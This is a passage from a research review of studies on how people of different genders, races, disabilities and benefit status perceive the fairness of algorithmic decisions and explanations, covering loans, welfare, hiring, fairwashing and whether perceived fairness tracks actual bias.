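The evidence is strongest for self-interest, at least for choices about one's own money, because Gaba and colleagues varied which gender the biased model favoured. Participants who invested for a client had nothing to gain themselves, but they also chose the fair model more often when the bias was against their own gender. The difference was 17 points for women and 7 for men. They may have imagined a client like themselves or felt loyal to their own gender.

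Self-interest explains the results on race less well. White participants in the study by Kim and colleagues lost as much from paying more as participants of colour did, yet their fairness ratings did not fall. Women also did not rate the hiring algorithm that favoured marginalised groups significantly differently from men, although many women might expect to benefit from it. They may not have expected to benefit, because the description mentioned no particular group.

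Experience of discrimination might explain the difference by race. Kim and colleagues also asked participants how likely each outcome was in their everyday lives, and people of colour rated doing worse than the friend as more likely than White participants did (4.07 against 3.50 out of 7). This fits with their having experienced it more often, but the researchers did not measure past discrimination, so they could only use race as a proxy for it. The explanation also does not easily extend to Haimson's results, in which disabled and transgender people were more negative about AI but Black people were more positive.

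White participants considered it more likely that a system would disadvantage their friend of colour (4.32) than themselves (3.50), and were also more inclined to question the outcome when the friend did worse. Since they had no experience of being people of colour, their answers probably reflect beliefs based on what they had heard or seen of discrimination against others.

Lima and colleagues asked participants which groups they considered marginalised. About 82% named racial minorities, 23% named women or men, 16% people on low incomes and 13% LGBTQ+ people. The bail results fit the explanation that these beliefs influence ratings, since White participants named racial minorities less often and gave lower ratings to the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups.

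The results of the hiring experiment do not fit that account well. Men were less likely than other participants to name women or LGBTQ+ people as marginalised, so they should have rated the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups lower than others did, but their ratings were not significantly lower. Perhaps most participants thought of race when they read about marginalised groups, even in a hiring scenario, so disagreement about women would have had little effect. Researchers could test this by naming the favoured group and asking about participants' beliefs before showing them the algorithm.

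The three accounts also overlap. A woman who has lost jobs to less qualified men has experienced discrimination, has reason to believe that women are disadvantaged, and has a financial interest in a fairer system. Researchers who record only her gender cannot separate their effects.

### Few of these studies vary the explanation

Few of these researchers varied the explanation itself, which is the most important gap for a bank deciding what to write in its refusal letters.

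| Study | What the researchers varied | Did they test whether explanations affect groups differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaba and colleagues | Direction and size of bias, returns, text or chart, warning | Only for text or chart, by gender |
| Röber and colleagues | Type of explanation | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Whether the participant or a friend did worse | No explanation |
| Lima and colleagues | Whom the algorithm favoured, information about past injustice | No explanation |
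| Lau and colleagues | Interviewer's apparent race and gender | No explanation |
| Haimson | Nothing, as this was a survey of attitudes | No explanation |
| Meyer and colleagues | Type of task, information about a second model | No explanation |

Lima and colleagues told participants how an algorithm treated different groups, which resembles a global description. But they changed the algorithm along with the description, so their results cannot show the effect of a better explanation of the same system.

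Gaba and colleagues came closest to testing whether women and men respond differently to the way information is presented. Their regression for the first experiment included an interaction between gender and format, but they do not report it among their significant results. Because their analysis made results look more significant than they were, the lack of a significant interaction is fairly good evidence that switching from charts to text affected women and men by similar amounts, though it is not evidence about explanations of an individual refusal.

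Researchers could adapt the design by Kim and colleagues to fill this gap. Half of the participants in each group would also read why the website had charged one person more. If people of colour had suspected discrimination and the reason was legitimate, such as a missed loan payment, their ratings should rise more than those of White participants, who had less reason to be suspicious. If the reason was closely linked to race, such as the person's neighbourhood, their ratings might fall instead. The study would need many more than 162 people of colour, because splitting that number across four versions would leave only about 40 in each.

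## Views of people who live under the decisions

In most experiments so far, participants imagined a decision or judged one about somebody else. A person who depends on a decision knows things that a short fictional case leaves out. A benefit claimant knows whether her rent is due before an eight-week wait ends, how the agency treated her last time and whether anyone answers its phone. She may need the same agency again next year, which gives her a reason not to complain.

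Amsterdam tested a system called Smart Check, which gave welfare applications a fraud risk score and sent the high-scoring ones to staff for extra checks. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the system disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without a clear reason or an effective way to contest the suspicion. The city suspended it in 2025. An applicant under false suspicion has to find documents, face an official and perhaps borrow money in the meantime, while a survey respondent considers that risk only in the abstract.

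Depending on AI decisions does not always make people more critical of them. Borrowers in India felt grateful to loan apps that charged them high fees, although welfare claimants in the largest experiment on this question were less willing than other people to let AI decide.

### Faster decisions and more wrongful refusals

In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom how much accuracy they would give up for speed in benefit decisions. The first of their three studies, in February 2022, had 987 American participants, about 20% of whom were claiming welfare benefits.

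Participants read that a public servant would take eight weeks on average to handle an application. An AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly refuse 5% to 30% more applicants. Participants judged all 36 combinations of speed and wrongful refusals on a scale from 0 ("definitely a public servant") to 100 ("definitely the AI program").

About half the participants answered from their own position. Claimants read "You are applying for a social benefit", and non-claimants read that someone else in their city was applying. On average, these participants accepted about 2.4% more wrongful refusals for each week saved. Claimants were 5.9 points less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide. The gap was widest, at about 13 points, when the AI was only slightly faster and slightly less accurate, which suggests that claimants' objections were not mainly about its performance.

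The second study, in September 2022, had 1,462 participants in the UK, about half of them on Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. Claimants were again less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by 5.7 points. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, the whole sample slightly preferred the human, with an average answer of 45.4.

In these two studies, "10% more wrongful refusals" could mean that the AI wrongly refuses 33% of applicants or 40%, if public servants wrongly refuse 30%. Dong and colleagues removed this ambiguity in their third study, in December 2024, by showing the resulting rate (33%) next to the percentage change. The 800 American participants, half of them claimants, repeatedly chose between two AI programs.

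| Change in the AI program | Effect on claimants' chance of choosing it | Effect on non-claimants' chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% shorter wait | +11 percentage points | +19 percentage points |
| 50% more wrongful refusals | −58 percentage points | −64 percentage points |

Claimants cared much less about speed than non-claimants did, which is surprising because claimants are the ones who wait. They did not care more about errors. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have other priorities that non-claimants fail to recognise. Since both options were AI programs, the study could not test whether claimants would prefer a human decision-maker.

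The first version of the article, a 2024 preprint by Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan titled *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, contained only the first two studies. It described the US study as exploratory because the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and it made the stronger claim that non-claimants have no insight into claimants' preferences. A Toulouse School of Economics listing gives a further revision date of 10 June 2026 but names no change. The university's repository record, last edited eight days later, has the same abstract and number of participants, so the revision date may reflect only a catalogue edit.

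### How large a six-point gap is

In the UK study, the average gap between claimants' and non-claimants' answers about the equally fast and accurate AI was much smaller than the variation among claimants. Answers had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, so the 5.7-point gap is about 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen claimant would be less willing than a randomly chosen non-claimant about 56% of the time.

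The gap between claimants and non-claimants looks more substantial when expressed in weeks of waiting. The regression coefficients imply that each week saved raised willingness to accept AI by roughly 3 points in the US study, so an AI would have to be nearly two weeks faster for claimants to accept it as readily as non-claimants did. In the UK study, where the normal wait was four weeks, each week saved raised willingness by about 9 points, so the gap was equivalent to about two thirds of a week.

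The size of the gap is also uncertain. The published confidence intervals, converted to points, run from about 1 to 11 in the US and about 3 to 8 in the UK. The test statistics reported with them imply a narrower range for the US and a wider one for the UK, but none of these ranges includes zero.

A survey of the general public can easily hide a gap of this size. If 20% of respondents are claimants, the overall average is only 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points above the claimants'. Suppose non-claimants average 52 and claimants 46. The overall average would be just under 51, and a newspaper could report that the public leans towards AI, although claimants, whose benefits depend on it, lean against it. If the averages were 30 and 24, the gap would be the same, but both groups would lean against AI.

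Researchers can avoid this by reporting claimants' answers separately. But with 200 claimants among 1,000 respondents, a single question like this one has only about a 74% chance of detecting a 5.9-point difference.

### Imagining the claimant's position

The other half of the participants in the first two studies answered from the other group's perspective. Non-claimants imagined applying for a benefit, while claimants took the view of a taxpayer. In the UK, these participants earned an extra £0.03 for each answer within five points of the other group's average, up to £0.60 in total.

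| | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Non-claimants' own answers, compared with claimants' | 5.9 points higher | 5.7 points higher |
| Non-claimants' guesses, compared with claimants' answers | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' guesses, compared with non-claimants' answers | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low |

In the US, when non-claimants imagined being applicants, their guesses were about as far from claimants' answers as their own opinions were. In the UK, their guesses were only about a quarter closer than their own opinions. Any study that asks people to imagine a refusal may have the same problem, although these participants rated their willingness to use AI, not its fairness.

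Payment may have helped a little in the UK, but the two studies also differed in country, benefit and waiting times. Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that UK non-claimants guessed better if they had claimed other benefits before, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon.

In the UK, claimants guessed non-claimants' views more accurately than non-claimants guessed theirs, and the difference between the two groups' errors has a z of about 2.7. In the US, the z is 0.7, partly because only 95 claimants made guesses. The published analysis also treats each group's true average as exactly known, although the US average for claimants was estimated from about 106 people. The evidence that non-claimants misjudge claimants is therefore stronger than the evidence that claimants guess more accurately than non-claimants do.

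Some UK participants also read that claimants could appeal to a public servant. They believed this, but reading it did not significantly change their willingness to let AI decide (p = 0.21). If the coefficient is on the same scale as the one for claimant status, the best estimate is a rise of about 2 points, with an interval from about −1 to 4. That would rule out a large effect, but the effect could still be nearly as big as the gap between claimants and non-claimants.

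Like many of the earlier experiments, all three studies recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel. According to the Max Planck Society, a follow-up project will use the infrastructure of Denmark's national statistics office to reach vulnerable people there. It may show whether claimants who avoid online panels object more strongly to AI or simply have other worries.

### Workshops with marginalised groups

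Woodruff, Fox and colleagues held five workshops with 44 people in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 for *A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2018). Two workshops were for people with low incomes and no college degree, two were for Black or mixed-race participants, and one was for Hispanic participants.

Each workshop lasted five hours. The researchers explained what algorithms are and presented three cases: job adverts that offered a man better-paid work than a woman, search suggestions that portrayed Black men and children as criminals, and a restaurant app that left out businesses in high-crime areas. Participants then worked out what they would do if they were in charge of the company's response. The researchers later interviewed eleven people who had seemed especially engaged, for about an hour each.

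Most participants had never heard of algorithmic unfairness, but they recognised it from their own experiences, such as police stops or shop staff following them around. One objected that a website was "just basing it on what they think I am" rather than on past behaviour. Most preferred human decisions to algorithmic ones.

Participants were much less troubled by statistical differences between groups than by a stereotype on the screen. Many saw small percentage differences as natural imperfections that nobody could fix, although these can add up over many decisions. A gap between a bank's approval rates for women and men might therefore alarm these participants less than one insulting sentence in a refusal letter, even if the gap did more harm.

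Google ran the workshops on its own premises, which may have influenced what participants said. The researchers spoke of "algorithmic discrimination" because they thought "fairness" might suggest too narrow an idea. That wording and the choice of cases may have encouraged negative reactions. The main cases concerned adverts, search and maps, so participants were not discussing decisions about their own loans or benefits.

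For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops about child welfare agencies, which investigate reports of abuse and neglect. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) cites an estimate that 37.4% of children in the United States experience an investigation by age 18.

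*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, a summary by Toi Āria, one of the project's partners, describes workshops with 83 participants, including families in the child welfare system, agency employees and service providers. General distrust of the existing system contributed significantly to their discomfort with algorithmic decisions. The researchers identified greater transparency and better communication as ways to increase comfort. But a mother who distrusts the agency because of how a caseworker treated her has little reason to change her mind when the agency explains its model's inputs. Workshops also cannot measure how much of the discomfort would remain if people trusted the agency.

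### Grateful borrowers in India

People can also trust a lender more than is good for them. Ramesh, Wang and colleagues (2022) interviewed 29 people who had used instant-loan apps in India, mostly in Karnataka and Tamil Nadu, for *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability*. These apps apply machine learning to data from borrowers' phones to decide on small loans, often within minutes. All 29 people had lost significant income during the COVID-19 pandemic. The interviews, by phone or video in four languages, lasted 55 minutes on average.

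Many borrowers saw loans from the apps as a favour. Banks had asked them for documents they did not have, and local moneylenders had harassed them. The apps took 20–25% of some loans in fees before paying out and charged interest of 15–35%, but borrowers felt obliged to accept the terms. One borrower lost friends and his job after a lender sent his photo and loan details to his contacts. Few participants criticised the apps, though they knew of such risks. One reasoned that the app had helped when everyone else had abandoned them, "so, we cannot find fault with the app".

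Some borrowers blamed themselves when they were refused loans. One woman, who was confident she was creditworthy, got no explanation and concluded, "Maybe I made some mistake while typing". Others felt ashamed and told nobody, so they could not find out whether their friends had been refused too.

Borrowers who suspected bias tended to work around it in ways that wouldn't appear in a count of complaints. One woman applied on her husband's phone because she thought the app might offer men more money. A dark-skinned borrower talked about lightening their face in photos in case the app's face recognition worked less well on dark skin.

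These borrowers could easily have given high scores on a fairness questionnaire. Some of their gratitude may have been meant for the lenders to hear, since several hoped the research would pass on their thanks to the loan companies, but their self-blame is hard to explain as politeness towards a lender. The researchers recruited through an agency and participants' own contacts, and included only people who had used the apps, so people who distrusted the apps from the start are missing.

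Ramesh and colleagues doubt that giving each borrower more information would be enough, because people who feel indebted may not use it to complain. They propose anonymous online spaces where borrowers could compare experiences and make demands together. The woman who blamed her typing might have learned there that others with good credit records had also been refused without explanation.

### Disabled job seekers and automated tests

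Some job seekers run into difficulty before there is any decision to explain. Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,735 American AI users for *The AI Quagmire* between July and October 2025, 1,070 of whom had a disability or health condition. People could answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language, which few surveys in this field offer.

Shock and Silverman (2026), in *Working with the Machine*, analysed answers from 362 people who had looked for work in the previous two years, 251 of them disabled. Of the 362, 42% had taken an automated test or interview and another 14% were unsure whether they had. People in either of these groups were asked about problems with such tests, and 197 answered. The table combines the study's counts with those that the American Foundation for the Blind published separately.

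| Problem with the test or interview | Disabled (about 136 people) | Non-disabled (about 61 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough time | 14 (10%) | 3 (5%) |
| Had to change something on their computer | 10 (7%) | 1 (2%) |
| Other trouble | 21 (15%) | 3 (5%) |

These numbers are very small. The difference in "other trouble" has a z of about 2.1 and would not have been significant if one more non-disabled person had had trouble. The difference in time could easily be due to chance. Among job seekers who described a particular test, 64% of those with disabilities and 59% of those without thought it was probably or definitely based on AI, so some of the problems may concern ordinary computer tests.

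The individual accounts are more informative than the percentages. A blind applicant closed their screen reader, the software that reads the screen aloud, because an English test warned against having other programs open, and then hired a friend to click the buttons. Another applicant could not hold a phone or turn their head to the right, and needed a caregiver's help to film their face from several angles. An autistic applicant thought the questions "seemed designed to weed out anyone who isn't neurotypical".

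The survey probably misses many people with worse problems. All participants already used AI, and 72% of those in the employment analysis had at least a bachelor's degree. Participants also had to recall tests from up to two years earlier. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) avoided this recall problem by having disabled participants complete a personality test, cognitive tests and an AI-scored video interview, then interviewing them about the experience.

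### What people ask of an explanation

Few of these participants answered direct questions about explanations, so their needs are partly inferred from their complaints. Those complaints suggest they want more than an explanation of how a model weighs its inputs.

People need explanations partly so they can contest decisions. The Indian borrower who blamed her typing needed to know what information the lender had recorded about her. She would learn from feature importance that income counted most, but she could not spot an error without seeing the recorded figure. A counterfactual such as "with a higher income, you would have received the loan" could even mislead her, because it assumes the recorded income is correct. It would help her only with a future application, although she may have good reason to challenge this decision.

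Experiments have tested the right to object more often than the information a person would need to use it. In the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, that right raised perceived procedural fairness, but in the UK benefit study, the chance to appeal had no clear effect. These results are compatible because someone may consider a decision fairer if she can appeal it and still want a human to make it. No participant in either study had to write an appeal, wait for an answer or risk annoying the agency.

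Participants also want a person to speak to. In the survey by Silverman and colleagues, 73% preferred a human to a chatbot for technical support that involved private information, regardless of race or disability. Experiments usually offer less human contact, such as an employee who checks uncertain cases but never talks to the applicant. The blind job seeker needed to ask someone before the test whether the screen reader could stay on. An explanation afterwards would have come too late, and might have attributed a low score to a lack of skill. Shock and Silverman want employers to explain prominently how to request adjustments, and to build tests that need as few adjustments as possible.

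People also ask why the system exists. One of the California workshop participants reasoned that somebody must have worked on a discriminatory system and wanted it that way, but could not understand why. Families who distrust a child welfare agency may likewise want to know what the agency hopes to achieve with a risk score, and who chose that aim. The explanations in the loan and hiring experiments do not address these questions and start with the factors that the model uses.

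The benefit studies by Dong and colleagues come closest to explaining why AI would be used, since participants learned that it would shorten the wait. Agencies often give that reason in public, but in the third study, speed mattered only about half as much to claimants as to non-claimants.

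## Whether perceived fairness tracks actual fairness

The Indian borrowers who found no fault with their loan apps may have been wrong. The interviewers could not check, because they did not know whom the apps had refused or why. In an experiment, researchers can build the system themselves, so they know its score on a fairness metric and can check whether people's fairness ratings track that score.

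A test of whether perceived fairness tracks actual fairness works best with two systems, one fair and one unfair. In an invented example, people rate the fairness of both systems from 1 to 7, either with or without an explanation.

| | Unfair system | Fair system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.4 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Explanation | 4.8 | 5.8 | 1.0 |

The explanation raised the unfair system's rating by 0.4 points, but people who saw the explanation were also much better at telling the two systems apart. Researchers who tested only the unfair system would have seen just the higher rating, which looks bad on its own.

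Two of the earlier experiments included such a comparison, and in both, people gave the fairer algorithm higher ratings. These were the model for predicting reoffending that put almost no weight on race and the "Masters" algorithm with similar error rates for every group.

### When people are told how fair a system is

In *Fairness and Explanation in AI-Informed Decision Making*, Angerschmid, Zhou and colleagues (2022) had 25 university students each judge 18 cases in which an AI system set a health insurance rate or decided how soon a patient would get treatment. In a third of the cases, the researchers told students outright that the system treated women and men differently, for example that men paid €30 more than women with a similar profile. In another third, they told students that it treated both alike, and in the rest they gave no information about this. The students then rated, from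 1 to 4, whether the system treated female and male applicants fairly overall.

Ratings were much lower after a statement about unequal treatment than after one about equal treatment (t = 7.8, where anything above about 2 is usually significant). The benefit of a reassuring statement over no statement was less certain. Its p-value of 0.023 was significant only after the researchers relaxed their significance threshold from 0.017 to 0.025.

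Explanations also raised fairness ratings, whether they showed similar and contrasting cases or feature importance. Students who had read about unequal treatment still gave higher ratings if they also saw feature importance. The study found no significant interaction between the explanation and the stated level of fairness (p = 0.405), and so no evidence that explanations helped students tell fair from unfair treatment.

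It is unsurprising that the ratings followed the statements, since students read whether the system treated women and men alike just before answering a question about exactly that. The experiment shows that people believe such statements and care about them, but not that they can discover unfairness themselves. A bank is unlikely to disclose in a refusal letter that it charges men more. The sample is also tiny, and the analysis treats 450 ratings as independent although they came from only 25 students, who may have differed a good deal in how strongly they reacted.

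### Bias through gender and bias through a women's college

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024), participants had to find the bias themselves. The 350 Americans, recruited through Prolific, saw a model's predictions about applicants for small online loans and judged whether each applicant would repay on time. The researchers had added a made-up gender to each of a set of real loan records so that women seemed to repay late more often, and a model trained on these records learned to favour men.

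The model used gender directly for some participants and the applicant's university for the others. Because some of the universities were women's colleges, university could serve as a proxy for gender, allowing the model to disadvantage women without having their gender on file. In both cases, each set of ten applicants contained five men and five women, and the model predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time. The women's rate was two thirds of the men's, and US anti-discrimination guidelines treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of discrimination.

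Some participants also saw how strongly each feature had counted for or against the applicant. The table shows what this explanation changed.

| Effect of the explanation on | Bias through gender | Bias through university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness between genders (1–5) | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Share of women whom participants expected to repay | −13 percentage points | −7 percentage points |
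| Women's rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |

The explanation revealed the bias when it showed a red bar next to the word "gender", but not when it showed one next to the name of a college. Goyal and colleagues tested the explanation's effect in each case separately, but their figures allow a direct comparison. The two effects differ by 1.00, with a standard error of about 0.19 (z ≈ 5), so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

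The other two rows are more worrying because participants who saw the explanation treated women worse in both versions, even where they had noticed the bias. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a prediction instead of challenging it. Some written comments support this. Participants judged colleges by their own ideas of prestige when they had no explanations, but tended to adopt the model's assessment when they had them, for example that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

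Before a second set of ten applicants, the researchers disclosed that the model had failed the four-fifths test. Some participants in the university version also learned which colleges were mostly attended by women. Among those who saw explanations too, the fairness rating fell by 0.66 points and the ratio of women's rate to men's rose by 0.16. This mostly undid the harm from the explanation. The ratio was only 0.03 higher than among participants who had seen neither an explanation nor a disclosure, and that difference is not significant. One participant reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

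All the models in this experiment were biased, so the drop of 0.89 points may have occurred because participants noticed that women did worse, or because they objected to a lender using gender at all. In the second case, they would also have marked down a model that used gender to women's advantage, or one in which gender made almost no difference.

### Fairwashing with true statements

Fairwashing means making an unfair system look fair through the explanation given for it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of over 300 publications, describes deliberate forms of it. In one, a company with an unfair model builds a second model that looks fair and presents it to an auditor as an explanation of the first. Researchers have also shown that a model's owner can manipulate the output of explanation tools such as LIME. LIME relies on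 altered cases, which often look unlike any real applicant. A bank's model could detect these cases and decide them on income alone, while still using gender to decide real applications. The explanation would then mention only income.

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested whether a company could achieve something similar without making any false statements. They used records of about 20,000 American law graduates who took the bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers, between 1991 and 1997. Their model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass.

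This model was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time. The model predicted failure for every Black man and a pass for everyone else, so the difference of 1.1 percentage points means that roughly 220 more Black men in the records passed than failed. By demographic parity and equal opportunity, the bias is as large as it can be, at 0% for Black men against 100% for everyone else. Predictive parity cannot be calculated, because the model predicted no passes for Black men.

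Eighty-three people on Prolific each judged eight candidates with the model's help. They saw one of three versions of the display:

- The basic version had the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model.
- A fuller version added statistics on the model's accuracy.
- The fullest version also had charts comparing the candidate's grades and other data with everyone else's, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

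The explanations were accurate but did not reveal how the model worked. The charts covered every item in the records, so participants could easily assume that the model used grades. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, so participants could not see that the model would have failed every Black man among them.

Participants with the fullest version agreed with 82.6% of the predictions, compared with 69.5% for the other two versions. They also followed the model more often when it was wrong. These figures combine predictions about Black men with predictions about everyone else, so part of the increase may have been unrelated to race. The extra data may just have made participants more confident that an ordinary candidate would pass.

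The evidence on perceived fairness is weaker. Ratings of whether the model was fair with respect to race rose from 3.9 out of 7 in the basic version to 4.8 in both fuller ones (p = 0.035). The other three fairness questions, on gender, bias in general and ethics, showed no significant effect. With Holm's correction for four tests, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0125, so the result for race would not count as significant. The averages on all four questions moved in the same direction, but with fewer than 30 people per version, that could be chance.

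Detection was low in every version, and this finding is more convincing than the differences between versions. In the basic version, 12 of the 28 participants mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the fuller versions. Only three of the 83 participants came close to naming what the model used, and none got it fully right. One participant wrote that the model had "no racial or gender bias". The discrimination was very crude, yet eight examples were not enough for people to find it, and a real applicant has only her own case to go on.

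### Displays that make bias easier to see

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* reports a series of loan studies with 818 non-experts. The researchers showed most participants a model that was biased against women and varied how the display presented the model's reasons. Participants understood the predictions well with LIME's bar charts. They understood much less with a set of line graphs that left them to work out the importance of each feature themselves, yet with these graphs they perceived the least bias and trusted the model most.

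Three controlled experiments followed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| What the researchers changed | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Added exact figures for each feature's effect to the line graphs | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replaced the biased model with a fairer one | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Used a busier display instead of a simpler one for the same biased model | −0.27 | +0.20 |

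The middle row is the most direct test of whether perceptions track actual fairness. The biased model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. The researchers trained the fairer model to approve similar shares of women and men, and of younger and older applicants. People perceived less bias in the fairer model, but the difference was modest for such a large change. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the biased model would perceive more bias than one who saw the fairer model only about 59% of the time.

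Changing the display had nearly as large an effect on perceived fairness as changing the model (0.27 against 0.33). A bank could therefore get much of the same improvement by redesigning its web page, which is cheaper than retraining its model but would not reverse any of the refusals women received.

The published p-values are all below 0.001, but these effects are less certain than that. Each version had only about 75 participants, and at that size an effect of 0.22 standard deviations has a z of about 1.3. The researchers probably counted each person's answers about seven loan applicants as separate observations. If those answers correlate at 0.4, the z-values for perceived bias are about 1.9, 2.9 and 2.4, in the order of the table. The evidence for an effect of the fairer model would then still be strong, but the evidence for an effect of adding exact figures would be borderline.

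Perceived bias was more closely linked to how participants thought the model would treat them than to how the model behaved. Those who expected the model to give them a loan, or who agreed that it would be right to refuse them, perceived about 0.98 standard deviations less bias than the others, three times the effect of replacing the model. However, researchers could not assign these expectations at random, and people who already think a model is fair may be more likely to expect a loan from it.

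These results probably don't contradict those on the bar exam model, because the two teams added different information. Kaufman and colleagues added figures for the effect of each feature, including the applicant's sex, so participants could see the bias directly, whereas Correll and colleagues deliberately left out anything of that kind. The busier display in the loan study also made bias harder to notice, much as the extra charts may have done for the bar exam. Information about the one feature that causes the problem seems to help, but adding other true facts around it can undo the benefit.

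People can also see bias in a model that is fair by the researchers' metric. Some participants called the fairer loan model discriminatory merely because sex and age were among its inputs. All 19 non-binary participants across the studies found both the fair and the biased models discriminatory. Those who saw the fairer model disagreed with the metric, but they had good reason to reject it, because it compared only women with men and the data had no category for anyone else.

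### Fairer decisions or more decisions?

Daish and colleagues checked whether people respond to actual unfairness by looking at their decisions rather than their ratings. They reported that explanations of an AI system's bias made people's parole decisions more even. For each participant, they measured the gap between the share of Black candidates and the share of White candidates denied parole. The average gap fell from 27 percentage points when participants decided alone to 19 with an AI recommendation and 14 with a recommendation and a bias explanation. The three conditions differed significantly.

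However, participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation and 32 with a bias explanation. Gaps between two percentages tend to be larger when they are based on fewer decisions, even if nobody is biased.

Imagine a participant who tosses a coin for every candidate. Among four Black and four White candidates, she might deny parole to three of the Black and two of the White ones, a gap of 25 points. The next coin-tosser might do the reverse, which is also a gap of 25 points because the researchers ignored its direction. The two gaps therefore don't cancel out when averaged. With n candidates of each race, the expected gap is

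C(2n, n) ÷ 4ⁿ

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. For n = 4, this is 70 ÷ 256, or 27.3%.

| Condition | Candidates of each race | Reported race gap | Coin-tosser's expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| AI recommendation | 8 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| Recommendation and bias explanation | 16 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

The match is close enough that the number of decisions could explain the whole improvement. The gap between male and female candidates shrank in the same way, from 22.9 to 18.8 to 11.7 points.

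Racial bias may still explain part of the gaps in the participants' decisions. People who read a candidate's criminal record make less random choices than coin flips, so chance alone should produce somewhat smaller gaps for them. But the figures cannot show that the explanation reduced any such bias.

Before the experiment, Daish and colleagues checked for this problem with a simulation on synthetic data and found that the growing number of questions made no significant difference to variability. They give no details of the simulation, and its result is hard to reconcile with the calculation above, in which the expected gap nearly halves. Ignoring the direction of the gaps was sensible, because otherwise a participant biased against White candidates would cancel out one biased against Black candidates. They could keep this measure and still remove the problem by comparing eight balanced decisions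 drawn from each condition.

Even a real improvement would be little evidence of whether people recognise an unfair system, because the researchers generated the bias pictures with random numbers and there was no actual model whose bias participants could have detected. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias in a picture 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, so they may have based many decisions on a misreading.

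### When the explanation fits some groups less well

A person can fully understand an explanation and still misjudge the system if the explanation is inaccurate. Popoola and Sheppard report evidence that explanations are systematically worse for demographic minorities.

A hypothetical bank uses a complicated model and explains its decisions with a simple formula, chosen to match as many of them as possible. Of 1,000 applicants, 900 belong to a majority and 100 to a minority. The formula matches the model's decision for 95% of the majority and 70% of the minority, which is 855 + 70 = 925 people, or 92.5%. The bank can truthfully advertise that figure, although 30 of the 100 minority applicants have received reasons that would have led to a different decision.

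The bank may have no incentive to make its explanations more reliable for minority applicants. Suppose another formula would reproduce 90% of the decisions for the minority but only 92% for the majority. It would match the bank's decisions for 20 more minority applicants but 27 fewer majority applicants, so software that selects formulas by overall accuracy would reject it. Minority applicants would then get the least reliable explanations because they are scarce in the data. If they judge the bank's fairness less accurately than others do, the cause may be these explanations rather than poor digital literacy.

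Explanations can also differ between groups because the model itself treats the groups differently. Popoola and Sheppard describe two hypothetical loan applicants who differ only in the group they belong to. Both receive the loan, so comparing approval rates would reveal no problem. But the model counts debt more heavily against one applicant and income more heavily in favour of the other. The first would be closer to a refusal if her debts grew. Neither applicant could discover this difference without also seeing the other's explanation.

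Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanation tools applied from outside a model cannot certify that its reasoning is fair. An auditor with access to the model and to the decisions on all applicants is in a much better position to judge its fairness than an applicant who has only a decision letter.

### Whose metric counts as actual fairness?

So far, researchers have chosen the standard of actual fairness against which participants' ratings are compared. Goyal et al. and Kaufman et al. used demographic parity, while Angerschmid et al. described equal treatment of people with similar profiles. A participant whose rating differs from the metric may have missed the bias, or may have seen it and not considered it unfair.

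The survey by Tong and colleagues shows how far the two can diverge. Although published in 2026, it collected its answers between November 2023 and January 2024. In one question, participants learned that a cancer prediction model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, and one trained only on Race B 78% accurate. They then rated the fairness of three possible final models:

- 88% accurate for both races;
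- 83% accurate for both;
- 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

By a metric that requires equal accuracy, the first two are fair and the third is not. Participants still gave the third the highest average rating whenever the separately trained models differed in accuracy. They rated it significantly higher than the second, in which Race A loses five points to make the races equal, but its lead over the first was less clear. When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred equal results.

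Rating accuracies of 88% for one group and 78% for another as fairer than 88% for everyone is strange, since nobody is worse off in the second case. Tong and colleagues suggest that people judge changes relative to the original accuracies. Participants may also have doubted that the better model was possible. Most rated their knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint of the scale, and they may have been judging which model was realistic.

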